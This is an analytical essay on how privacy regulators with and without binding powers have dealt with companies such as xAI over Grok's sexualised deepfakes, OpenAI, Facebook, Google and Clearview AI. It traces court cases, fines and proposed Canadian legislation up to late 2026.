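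Dufresne's office also rejected the argument from xAI and X Corp. The companies' privacy policies describe how they collect users' posts, prompts and images, and xAI's also covers what Grok produces. Because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, they were responsible for obtaining the express consent of the people in the pictures, and they admitted that they had no process for doing so. The office accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network, but replied that the companies had created this difficulty through the service's design. If they could not check consent, they had to have safeguards that prevented the images.

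In its privacy impact assessment, xAI had listed sexual exploitation and blackmail among the possible misuses of Grok. It expected limits on logged-out users to reduce the problem, and it rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It did not consider that large numbers of ordinary users might make them at once. X Corp. did not update its own assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the tool's release. In that update, it cited the December episode as evidence that its incident protocol worked.

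### Five recommendations and one refusal

The office concluded that both companies had broken PIPEDA's rules on consent and on appropriate purposes, and it made five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies show that their safeguards can prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for spotting and reducing privacy problems in image tools and other new products | Six months | Accepted; the companies said they already had such processes and were refining them |
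| Provide an independent audit of Grok's safeguards, with statistics, until the problem is fully resolved | Every year | Accepted |
| Document regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted; xAI said it had already started extra checks |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and better internal reviews, which the office understood xAI was already exploring | Three months | Accepted |

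The companies said a suspension was not warranted because they had already acted. They had made Grok better at recognising requests to remove clothing and at detecting images of minors, and xAI had stopped people without a paid subscription from making images or videos in the Imagine section of its app. The restriction lost xAI some free users, but a suspension would also have cut off paying customers.

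Three of the four recommendations the companies accepted covered things they said they were already doing or that the Commissioner's office believed they were already considering. Only the fourth, an independent audit, was clearly new. The companies also offered quarterly reports with evidence that the safeguards worked, which the office had not requested. These offers are useful, because an outside auditor might discover that the safeguards fail. But accepting four of the five recommendations makes the companies look more compliant than they were, because the one they refused was the only measure that would have stopped the images immediately.

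Dufresne told reporters he had wanted the suspension because a company whose product is offline has a reason to repair it quickly. "So press pause, fix the issue given the harms", he said (Narcity, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). Without a suspension, xAI could earn money from the tool while repairing it. The company did not comment that day.

The office left the complaint "not resolved". It recognised that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but said they had not shown that these worked. X Corp. claimed that its early measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half but did not give the original number, so the number of remaining images could still be large. Dufresne said it had to fall "to almost zero, if not zero" (Bryant, 2026, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*).

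### After the findings

In June Dufresne said he would consider his other options if the companies' progress did not satisfy him. The main one is to apply to the Federal Court. Counting from publication, the progress report on warnings and reviews was due around 11 September 2026, and the documents with a six-month deadline are due around 11 December. A handful of news and web searches in early December found no public account of a report arriving, a court application or a further change to the tool. The office may well have received reports without announcing them, because the companies promised them to the office, not to the public.

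### Comparing the two companies

Both companies avoided the recommendation that would probably have cost them most. xAI openly refused to suspend a product that people were paying for. OpenAI never refused so bluntly, but it did not agree to stop collecting data from social media and forums or to seek consent for the data it copies, and nearly all of its pre-training data had been copied from websites. The findings include no cost figures, so this ranking is inferred from what each measure would have required. Their responses fit the idea that a company weighs each recommendation separately and refuses those that would cost more to follow than to refuse.

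The official outcomes, with OpenAI's case "conditionally resolved" and xAI's not, make the companies look further apart than they were. The outcomes differ partly because the federal office accepted a substitute from OpenAI but not from xAI. It apparently relied largely on OpenAI's own account of its filter's benefits, since the four offices had not tested the newer models that use it, but it insisted on proof that xAI's safeguards worked. The stricter approach to xAI may reflect the harms involved. A fake sexual image of a child does immediate damage to an identifiable person, while the harm from having one's forum posts in a training set is more diffuse.

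OpenAI also had much less to lose from the findings. The investigation covered two models that it had already retired, so it could accept that they were a problem without giving up anything it still sold. Technology companies regularly replace old models, and OpenAI might have retired these two on the same dates without a regulator's involvement. xAI faced a demand to switch off its current product. The two cases would be easier to compare if the offices had asked OpenAI to suspend the version of ChatGPT that people were using in 2026.

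The filter is the strongest evidence in either case that persuasion can get a company to make an expensive change. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as one of the improvements that OpenAI made during the investigation and in response to the regulators. But the federal Commissioner's advice was not the only pressure, because OpenAI was also dealing with three provincial offices that could issue orders, and it had commercial reasons to keep private details out of ChatGPT's answers. The smaller steps are easier to credit to the Canadian offices, because a company would have little reason to write a blog post for Canadians or promise the regulators quarterly reports unless the regulators had asked for something.

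In the xAI case, it is also hard to tell how much the Commissioner influenced the companies, because Britain, the European Union and California investigated the deepfakes too, and the companies tightened their safeguards for users everywhere. The yearly independent audit is the commitment to the Commissioner that most clearly goes beyond what the companies were already doing. Its value depends on what he can do if the auditor reports that Grok still produces the images.

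## After a refusal: court cases and new laws

If the yearly audits show that Grok still makes sexualised deepfakes, Dufresne can take xAI to the Federal Court. He has until about June 2027 to apply, or longer if the court allows. His office's longest case of this kind, against Facebook, began with findings in April 2019 and has still not produced a binding order. Some refusals end in a negotiated settlement. Many people assume that refusals eventually push legislators to give the regulator more power.

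### Facebook and the personality quiz

In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, then a professor at the University of Cambridge, put a personality quiz on Facebook. At the time, Facebook let outside apps read the profiles of the people who installed them and of all their friends. Only about 272 Canadians installed the quiz, but it exposed the data of more than 600,000. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, bought data from the quiz and used it to target political messages before the 2016 American election, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Canada (Privacy Commissioner) v. Facebook, Inc* (2024). Facebook removed the quiz in 2015 and asked the consultancy to delete the data. It did not tell the people affected, and it suspended Kogan and Cambridge Analytica only in 2018, after the press reported that they might have kept the data.

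Canada's Privacy Commissioner, then Daniel Therrien, investigated Facebook with his counterpart in British Columbia. They published their findings on 25 April 2019 (Promislow, Poirier and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*). They found that Facebook had not obtained valid consent, had protected the data poorly and had not taken responsibility for it. Facebook disputed the findings and rejected the recommendations, including that it let the regulators audit its privacy practices for five years.

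In February 2020 Therrien applied to the Federal Court. The court hears PIPEDA cases afresh, so he could not simply ask the judge to enforce his report and had to prove his case like any other litigant.

The Commissioner lost the first round in April 2023, when the judge, Michael Manson, dismissed his application and described himself as being in an "evidentiary vacuum". The Commissioner had not used his powers to compel evidence from Facebook. He had called no expert to explain what the company could have done differently, and no Facebook users to say what they had understood. This weakness may come from the ombudsman model, because a regulator that expects to settle most cases has little reason to gather evidence fit for a trial. Or the office may have misjudged what the judge would want.

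On 9 September 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the test for consent is what a reasonable person would have understood, so Facebook's own documents were enough evidence and the Commissioner did not need testimony from individual users. By accepting terms of about 4,500 words, people signing up also agreed to a data policy of about 9,100 words. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had told the U.S. Senate that he imagined most people did not read all of it. The friends of people who took the quiz never had a chance to read the quiz's own policy or refuse.

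Facebook had argued that it could not read the privacy policies of all the apps on its platform, which numbered 41 million by 2013. The judges answered that Facebook had created this problem itself by inviting the apps in to make money. Dufresne's office reasoned similarly in 2026, when it told xAI and X Corp. that the design of their service had made consent difficult to check. A court that followed the appeal ruling would probably be receptive to his case against them.

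### A win without a remedy

The Commissioner had asked the court to declare that Facebook broke the law between 2013 and 2015. He also wanted it to order the company to obtain proper consent, monitor outside apps and submit its technical changes for approval, with the court supervising. Facebook replied that the case was effectively moot because it had since stopped apps from requesting data about users' friends and had rewritten its terms.

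The judges did not accept that the orders were too sweeping, but they were unwilling to make orders that might have no effect. The events were by then about a decade old, and nobody had argued in detail whether the evidence still described the company. The court therefore declared the breach, gave the two sides 90 days to report whether they could agree on a remedy, and kept control of the case. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer in Halifax, told National Magazine that keeping control of the case was unusual because the court will supervise the order.

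Delay postpones the cost of complying, and it can also make an order pointless if the company has moved on to a different product. An AI developer would benefit more from this than most companies, because it may replace a model within a year or two. OpenAI had retired both of the models at issue before the Canadian regulators finished their report.

The two sides had not reached a remedy when Facebook applied to the Supreme Court of Canada in November 2024, and the next month the appeal court put its own order on hold, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 to take the case and heard it on 19 March 2026, with seven outside parties joining the argument. *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* (Swift, 2026) reported that the judges repeatedly put Facebook's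 lawyer on the defensive, though questions at a hearing are a poor guide to the result. The court reserved its decision, and there was no public sign of a judgment by early December 2026.

Dufresne said in an interview that after a final victory in court he would negotiate a remedy with the company, now called Meta, and that the remedy could include fines and changes to how Meta obtains consent (Swift (2026), in *Canadian privacy commissioner eyes fines, consent changes in Facebook case*). PIPEDA does not list fines among the remedies a court can order after a finding like this one, so any fine would probably need Meta's agreement.

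American authorities got far more money from the same scandal. The Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion and required it to set up a privacy programme with independent assessments. Digital Journal's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico in Cambridge* (2026) reports that Meta then agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states, some of them tied to Cambridge Analytica. It also reports that in October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion more to New Mexico, a state with about two million people. These courts and agencies are in Meta's home country and apply laws that carry penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much any single power mattered. They also weren't always quicker, as the New Mexico order came more than eight years after the scandal broke.

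The earlier example of refusal used six years as the length of a slow court case. The Facebook case has already taken more than seven and a half years since the findings. At the same 10% discount rate, a company deciding whether to refuse would value a loss that far away at a little less than half its face value.

### An old letter as a defence

Facebook also based an argument on its earlier cooperation with the Commissioner's office, which had investigated its handling of outside apps in 2008 and 2009. The office first recommended that Facebook stop giving apps information about people who had not installed them, the route Kogan's quiz later used. Facebook was planning a new permissions screen, and the office dropped the recommendation, partly because many apps were social by nature. In September 2010 it wrote to Facebook that the company had satisfied its commitments, while encouraging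 it to keep improving its oversight of developers.

Ten years later, Facebook relied on that letter in court. It invoked estoppel, a rule that can stop a public body from going back on its word, and officially induced error, a defence for someone who broke the law because an official gave them wrong advice. The appeal court rejected both. It found the letter ambiguous, and held that such a statement, made over a decade earlier, could not prevent the Commissioner from doing his statutory duty. It also pointed out that the fresh-hearing rule, which had earlier made much more work for the Commissioner, meant his 2010 opinion could not settle whether Facebook had obeyed the law.

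The judges nevertheless said they understood the argument, and they warned officials against making near-categorical statements about fast-changing technology. The warning is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone who negotiates with AI developers. OpenAI might cite the "conditionally resolved" outcome of its ChatGPT case if a later commissioner objects to how it collects training data. The Facebook ruling suggests that this defence would fail, but it might still take up the office's time.

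### Google and a search for one person's name

In June 2017 someone complained to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that a Google search for their name brought up old articles about their arrest. They had been charged over an allegation that they had not told a sexual partner about their HIV status, and prosecutors had later stayed the case. Google first argued that PIPEDA did not cover its search engine, partly because the law exempts journalism. The Commissioner asked the Federal Court to decide. The court ruled against Google in 2021, and the appeal court upheld that ruling in October 2023.

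The office could then finish its investigation. In *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service's compliance with its obligations* (2025), published on 27 August, it found that Google had broken the law and recommended that it stop showing the articles in searches for that person's name. The articles would stay online and still appear in other searches. Google refused. Nearly a year later, close to the one-year limit that PIPEDA normally sets, the office applied to the Federal Court for an order to carry out the recommendation. It announced the application in *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026).

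The Commissioner is also asking the court to make Google remove, if necessary, any related text in AI Mode, its AI-written search answers, according to CKOM. The complaint was originally about a list of links, but it now partly concerns a generative AI system because Google's search product has changed during the more than nine years the complainant has waited.

The Commissioner could lose, since the judge will not have to accept the office's reading of PIPEDA. In *canada right to be forgotten and search engines* (2025), Barry Sookman, a lawyer who represents Facebook before the Supreme Court, criticises the finding. He points out that the office found no breach of the Act's specific rules on collecting, using or disclosing information. It relied instead on the general requirement that a company's purposes be appropriate, which he calls problematic.

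### Two cases that reached an end

The case against Globe24h, the Romanian website that republished Canadian court decisions, took about a year and seven months from the Commissioner's findings to judgment. It was quick largely because Radulescu never appeared to contest it. The order to delete the decisions had no force in Romania, but A.T. and the other complainants could use the court's declaration that Radulescu had broken Canadian law to ask Google to remove links to the republished decisions. Google's policy allowed such requests for material that a court had found unlawful, though Google did not promise to act on them.

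The site later went offline. The Canadian court could not have forced this, and the timing alone does not show why it happened. Radulescu was also facing a fine from the Romanian regulator, and his business had little future once the links disappeared, because it depended on people finding their names through a search engine. Either the fine or the loss of the links could have been enough to shut the site down.

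Switzerland is a better test, because the company fought the case to the end and then had to comply. The Swiss data protection commissioner, Hanspeter Thür, had much the same powers as Canada's. He could investigate, make recommendations, and go to court if a company refused to follow them. In September 2009 he recommended changes to Google Street View, which shows photographs of streets taken from passing cars. Google's software blurred faces and number plates automatically but missed some. Google rejected most of his recommendations, and he sued that November.

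In March 2011 the Federal Administrative Court largely agreed with Thür and required Google to blur every face and number plate, by hand if necessary. Google said that it might have to close the service in Switzerland, but it stayed after the Federal Supreme Court eased the requirement in May 2012. The court tolerated an error rate of about 1%, provided that Google made it easy for people to have the remaining images blurred. Google had to make people fully unrecognisable around sensitive places such as schools, hospitals and women's shelters, and stop publishing views over fences into private gardens unless the residents agreed.

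Thür got a binding result within three years, though a weaker one than he had recommended. He had sued within about two months of his recommendation, while the Canadian office waited ten months with Facebook and a year with Google. Street View was also still running in the same form, so a court order could still change how it operated. And Google had a large office in Zurich, which made it hard to ignore a Swiss court.

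| Case | Findings or recommendation | Latest step | Time between them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View, Switzerland | September 2009 | Final ruling, May 2012 | 2 years 8 months | Google had to change the service, though less than the regulator wanted |
| Globe24h, Canada | June 2015 | Judgment, January 2017 | 1 year 7 months | $5,000 award; site later went offline, cause unclear |
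| Facebook, Canada | April 2019 | Supreme Court hearing, March 2026 | 6 years 11 months | Declaration of a breach, on hold |
| Google search results, Canada | August 2025 | Court application, August 2026 | 1 year | None yet |

### Meta's compliance letter

While Meta was fighting the Commissioner over Cambridge Analytica, it reached an agreement with him on account access. Many Canadians had complained that they could not get back into Facebook or Instagram accounts that hackers had taken over or Meta had disabled. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published Meta's compliance letter on 3 December 2026.

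Dufresne's office had raised the problem with Meta informally in February 2025. Meta described improvements, including new recovery pages for hacked accounts, but the complaints kept increasing. Dufresne opened a formal investigation in April 2026 and had a written agreement about seven months later. This is mild evidence that even a regulator that cannot issue orders gets more from a company once it starts a formal process.

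Meta promises to use "reasonable efforts" to keep its commitments within six months. It will make the appeal process for disabled accounts easier to find, ask only for the personal information an appeal needs, and keep improving how accurately it disables accounts. It must also report on its progress, and the Commissioner can request documents to check this. In return, he suspends the investigation and will end it if he is satisfied. The letter states that it is neither an admission by Meta nor a finding against it.

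If Meta breaks its promises, the Commissioner must give it written notice of the problem and 30 days to fix it before he can resume the investigation. The penalty is therefore a return to the position before the agreement, with a report and perhaps a court case still years away. But the letter leaves all the Commissioner's other powers intact.

PIPEDA has a firmer instrument, the compliance agreement, which Parliament added in 2015. If a company breaks one, the Commissioner can, without first completing an investigation, ask the Federal Court to order it to comply, so companies have a clear reason to prefer a letter. The commitments in this letter look inexpensive next to what the Commissioner wants in the Facebook case, which Meta has litigated for almost seven years. The two responses fit the pattern of companies accepting inexpensive requests and resisting expensive ones.

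### New Zealand after Facebook's refusal

New Zealand seems to offer the best support for the idea that refusals lead to stronger laws. In March 2018 its Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards, announced that Facebook had broken the country's Privacy Act. Facebook had refused a man's request for personal information about himself held on other people's accounts. When Edwards asked to see the information to judge whether the refusal was justified, Facebook replied that the Act did not apply to it and that it did not have to comply. Edwards named the company publicly, which was one of the few things he could do.

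The Privacy Act 2020 came into force in December 2020. It applies to any overseas organisation that carries on business in New Zealand, whether or not it has an office there. The Privacy Commissioner can issue compliance notices, which require an organisation to do something or stop doing something, and can order organisations to give people access to their information. The Human Rights Review Tribunal, a specialist court, can enforce the notices and the orders.

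Facebook's refusal in 2018 may have affected the details of the new powers that followed in 2020, but it did not prompt the bill that created them. The government had introduced the bill eight days before Edwards announced his finding, and the bill grew out of a Law Commission review that had recommended compliance notices in 2011. A parliamentary committee clarified how the bill would apply to overseas organisations in 2019, soon after Facebook had provided a vivid example of the problem.

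Parliament also declined Edwards's request for civil penalties of up to NZ$1 million for organisations. It instead set a maximum fine of NZ$10,000 for ignoring a compliance notice, a small sum for a company of Facebook's size. His office issued its first compliance notice in 2021, to New Zealand's central bank.

### Switzerland's revised law

Swiss legislators took much longer. Their revised data protection act came into force on 1 September 2023, fourteen years after Google turned down Thür's recommendations. The regulator can now order a company to change or stop its use of personal data, and a company that disagrees has to appeal. Under the old law, the regulator had to sue and wait for the result before it could force a change.

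The regulator still cannot impose fines, but criminal courts can fine individuals up to 250,000 francs for offences that include deliberately disobeying its orders. Some foreign companies that process a lot of data about people in Switzerland must also appoint a representative there.

The Swiss government reformed the law mainly to keep up with the European Union's data protection rules and a revised Council of Europe treaty. The Street View case probably had little to do with the reform. Thür won much of that case under the old law, so it was a weak argument for replacing that law.

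### Canada's three bills

The Canadian government has tried three times in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. Bill C-11 of 2020 and Bill C-27 of 2022 both lapsed before Parliament passed them. *Bill C-36*, the law firm Fasken's guide to the third attempt, attributes C-27's slow progress partly to the government's decision to combine it with a widely criticised AI law. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, leaves out AI legislation.

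Like its predecessors, C-36 would create a regulator that can issue orders and impose administrative penalties. The penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater in each case. The process would start with a notice of contravention, which could include a proposed order and penalty. The company could ask for a review of the notice and then appeal to the Federal Court. As in Switzerland, the company would therefore have to start any challenge, though a determined company could spend years on appeals.

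The bill would also expand people's right to sue. Once the regulator or a court had found that a company broke the law, the people affected could bring their own claims, subject to a two-year time limit. A company that refused to fix a problem might therefore face many private claims as well as action by the regulator. For a company with millions of Canadian users, such as Facebook, these claims could matter more than the penalties.

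However, none of these powers would go to Dufresne. C-27 would have kept the Privacy Commissioner in charge and given him more authority. C-36 would move private-sector privacy to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission with five full-time members. One of them, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate and issue the notices, which the commission would review. The cabinet would appoint the members, and the commission would report through a minister, whereas Dufresne reports directly to Parliament, as ombudsmen traditionally do.

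The commission does not exist yet. The online harms bill, C-34, would create it, so C-36 cannot take effect unless C-34 also passes. C-36 had reached only first reading when Fasken wrote in June, and the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34’s Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) was still discussing C-34 as a bill in mid-September. The post argues that C-34's ban on social media for people under sixteen would probably not survive a constitutional challenge. A dispute over that ban could delay the privacy regulator's new powers. The government has again tied privacy reform to something more controversial, as it did with C-27.

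### Do refusals cause reform?

Facebook refused the Canadian Commissioner's recommendations in April 2019, and Bill C-11 followed the next year. The xAI findings came out on 11 June 2026, and Bill C-36 followed four days later. The timing may suggest a link between the cases and the bills, but it doesn't establish one.

Four days is too short to draft a long privacy statute. Fasken says that observers widely expected the bill after the government published its national AI strategy on 4 June, and *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of carrying out that strategy. The Facebook refusal is a more plausible cause of C-11, but a parliamentary committee had already recommended powers to make orders and impose fines in February 2018, weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, and Stoddart had asked for stronger powers in 2013.

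European Union data protection rules could also explain the reforms in all three countries. The European Commission recognises Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland as protecting personal data well enough for European companies to send it there without extra safeguards. Losing this status would be expensive for business, and the European Union tightened its own rules in 2018. All three governments therefore had a reason to strengthen their laws even if no company had refused a recommendation.

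The choice of examples is also a problem, because people are more likely to notice and remember a refusal that came before a reform than one that led to nothing. A proper test of the claim would compare countries where companies refused with similar countries where they did not, and three cases are too few for that. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that a refusal gives reformers a good example and can affect the wording of a bill already on its way.

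Canada also shows that a bill has little effect until it passes. More than seven years after Facebook's refusal, the Privacy Commissioner still has the same powers over companies. A company that expects two out of three bills to fail has little reason to change its behaviour because of a new one, particularly since new penalties do not normally apply to past conduct.

Reform can also favour the companies. C-36 would widen the exceptions to consent, and Fasken gives training AI models on publicly accessible information as an example. A central finding of the four Canadian regulators in May 2026 was that OpenAI had used such information without valid consent. If Parliament passes the bill in its present form, the new commission could order companies to obey the law, but some of the conduct that OpenAI refused to give up might no longer break it.

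## The same conduct before regulators with different powers

Supporters of Bill C-36 assume that companies would behave differently if a regulator could give them orders. Testing this requires a case in which regulators with and without binding powers objected to the same company's conduct at about the same time. Three disputes come close: Clearview AI's collection of faces, Grok's sexualised images, and the use of personal data to train AI models. None is a clean test, because the regulators rarely asked for exactly the same thing and each knew what the others were doing.

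### Clearview leaves Canada

Clearview copies photographs of people from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube without asking the people pictured, converts each face into a set of measurements and stores the result indefinitely. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of someone and gets back matching pictures and links to their source pages. Clearview held about 30 billion facial images by 2023, and a Czech article by Vlačihová is titled *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces").

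In early 2020 the federal Privacy Commissioner and the regulators of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec began a joint investigation. By July Clearview had stopped marketing its service in Canada. In February 2021 the four offices reported that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada and delete those it already had. Iyer (2026), in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, a British Columbia Court of Appeal ruling, records that the company confirmed it no longer had Canadian clients, called the other two recommendations unjustified and said it could not carry them out.

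In December 2021 the three provincial regulators turned the recommendations into orders, which the federal office had no power to do. This is probably the best comparison available, because the company, conduct and evidence were identical and only the regulators' powers differed.

Clearview challenged all three orders in court. According to Iyer, it has kept collecting faces worldwide since leaving Canada, including those of people in British Columbia. More than four years under a binding order had therefore done no more than the federal office's advice to make Clearview follow the two recommendations it had refused.

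The orders did put the provinces in a stronger legal position. Clearview had to start the litigation, whereas a federal commissioner would have had to sue and prove the case from scratch. In British Columbia, the judges asked on most points only whether the regulator's decision was reasonable. The regulator won in December 2024 and again in February 2026. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), Clearview asked the court in April 2026 to hear a further appeal, and by early June the court had not decided whether to hear it.

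Alberta's regulator had less success. It ordered Clearview to stop collecting Albertans' faces and delete the ones it had, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. In May 2025 a judge agreed that the province's privacy law covered the company, but held that parts of the law infringed freedom of expression, according to another firm, Torkin Manes. The problem was an exception that lets companies use "publicly available" information without consent. Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025) explains that the judge found the definition of that term too restrictive and read it down. A regulator that issues an order therefore risks having a court limit its own statute. The ruling also matters for AI developers, who rely on material that anyone can find online.

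### Did Clearview obey or just leave?

On a simple count, Clearview complied with one of the three recommendations, and it had done so seven months before the regulators made them. Iyer thought the timing suggested that the company left because of the investigation. If so, the four offices achieved their first recommendation just by investigating. But three of the four could issue orders, so the episode is weak evidence of what the federal office would have achieved alone.

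Clearview also lost little by leaving Canada. Its Canadian clients were a small part of its market, some of them only on free trials, and it kept its database. It then argued that a province could not keep regulating a business that had left, since any company has a right to withdraw from a place whose rules it dislikes. Iyer rejected this, quoting the Alberta judge's statement that the rule of law would mean little if a company could "escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction". The court also treated the departure as temporary, so it upheld the ban on serving clients in British Columbia even though Clearview had none there.

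The departure changed very little for the people in the pictures. Although police in Vancouver could no longer search for a face, police in other countries could still search for the faces of people in Vancouver. Similarly, very little would change for a country's residents if an AI developer withdrew its chatbot from the country but kept a model trained on their posts.

### What Illinois obtained

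Clearview said it could not do what Canadian regulators wanted, but it had agreed to something similar during litigation in Illinois. It undertook to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block clients from searching those it already had. British Columbia's commissioner asked why it could not do the same for his province, and Iyer found that the company never explained. Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban* quotes a reply in which Clearview argued that even the Illinois measures would not fully satisfy the Canadian recommendations. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to take no measures.

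The difference seems to be who could make Clearview pay. Illinois has a biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and American courts can seize an American company's assets. The database included millions of Illinois residents, so damages could have ruined the company. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of related American lawsuits that gave the people in the database a claim on 23% of Clearview's value.

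This comparison favours the leverage view, but it contrasts private lawsuits with public regulation as well as home with abroad, because no Illinois regulator negotiated with Clearview as the Canadian offices did. The Illinois measures were also limited, and Clearview offered them to try to avoid something worse. Still, they show that at least a partial technical fix was possible for one place, so when Clearview said it could do nothing for British Columbia, it was unwilling rather than unable to act.

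### Fines from Europe

European regulators have stronger powers than the Canadian provinces. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, they can order a company to delete data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, for a total of €90.5 million. The French regulator had first given Clearview two months to stop collecting faces and delete its data, and received no answer. In 2023 it added €5.2 million because Clearview had still not shown that it had complied.

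None of these regulators had announced a payment from Clearview by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Clearview argued that the Dutch fine was unenforceable and that the GDPR did not apply to it, saying it had no offices or customers in the European Union. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is not going well so far.

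Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and destroy those it had. A tribunal largely upheld the regulator's finding against the company in 2023. In August 2024 Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind announced that she would not spend further resources on Clearview, although the order still stood.

Clearview did fight in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and told it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal cancelled both the fine and the order in October 2023. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the tribunal thought Clearview's activities were sufficiently linked to Britain but were not of a kind the law covers. The tribunal had accepted that the law did not extend to work for foreign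 police forces and governments.

A higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it held that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of British residents and that having foreign governments as clients did not put the company outside the regulator's jurisdiction. John Edwards, who as New Zealand's commissioner had publicly named Facebook in 2018, was by then the UK commissioner and welcomed the ruling. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* notes that almost three and a half years after the fine, the tribunals had settled only whether the ICO was allowed to impose it.

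The courts have not finally settled whether the law covers Clearview. The company took the question to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on 19–21 October 2026 and had given no judgment by early December. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is sufficiently related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes it outside the law. If the ICO wins on all three points, the case returns to the first tribunal, which must decide whether the company deserved the penalty.

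One of Clearview's arguments may explain why it refuses to comply with any authority except its home courts. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports the company's claim that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview collects faces without regard to where people live, so it presumably cannot reliably identify those of UK residents. In the earlier comparison of complying and refusing, the cost of complying would then be the value of the whole company. A £7.5 million fine could not outweigh that, even if the ICO could collect it immediately.

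Fines also take a long time to collect from companies that do have European offices. Ireland regulates Meta, TikTok and Google for much of the European Union because their European headquarters are in Dublin. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes it. The companies Ireland fined have postponed payment, while Clearview has mostly ignored the demand to pay, but regulators have collected little money in either case.

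The Clearview cases count against the persuasion view, since the company rejected the one regulator that could only make recommendations on every important point. They give the powers view little more support, because regulators in British Columbia, France and the Netherlands that could issue orders or fines did no better. But Clearview is an extreme case, because its business consists of the conduct that the regulators object to. A developer has more room to give way when the disputed practice is only one feature of a larger product.

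### Grok in January 2026

Governments reacted to Grok's sexualised images within days. xAI tightened Grok's safeguards on 8 and 14 January 2026, so a regulator that first acted after 14 January cannot have caused either change.

Some official demands came before the first change. On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to deal with the images and warned that X could lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January itself, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Such an order prepares for a possible case but does not require a change to the product. Nobody had yet fined the companies or cut off their service.

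Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI and that their replies relied too much on users reporting bad images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another on 14 January, and he could pursue xAI in its home state without having to enforce across a border.

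Several other bodies acted once the changes were in place. On 16 January Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop, and the Japanese government said it had asked X for improvements. Japan's AI law has no penalties, so Japan's position was the closest to Canada's. The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January, and the ICO opened its own on 3 February. The ICO's investigation was still open in October, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*. A later penalty from these investigations cannot explain what xAI did in January, though the prospect of one might.

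The timing of the 14 January change fits both the powers view and the leverage view, so it does not show which is right. The change came four days after the first block, but also two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and while newspapers around the world were covering the story. On 9 January, three American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Those stores serve most of the world's phones, so removal would have hurt xAI far more than losing Malaysia.

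X announced on 14 January that it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal. The company sorted countries by what their laws prohibited, regardless of market size or the regulator's power to impose fines. A regulator that can only make recommendations may therefore get more out of a clear prohibition, even one it cannot enforce, than out of a general principle such as PIPEDA's rule that a company's purposes must be "appropriate".

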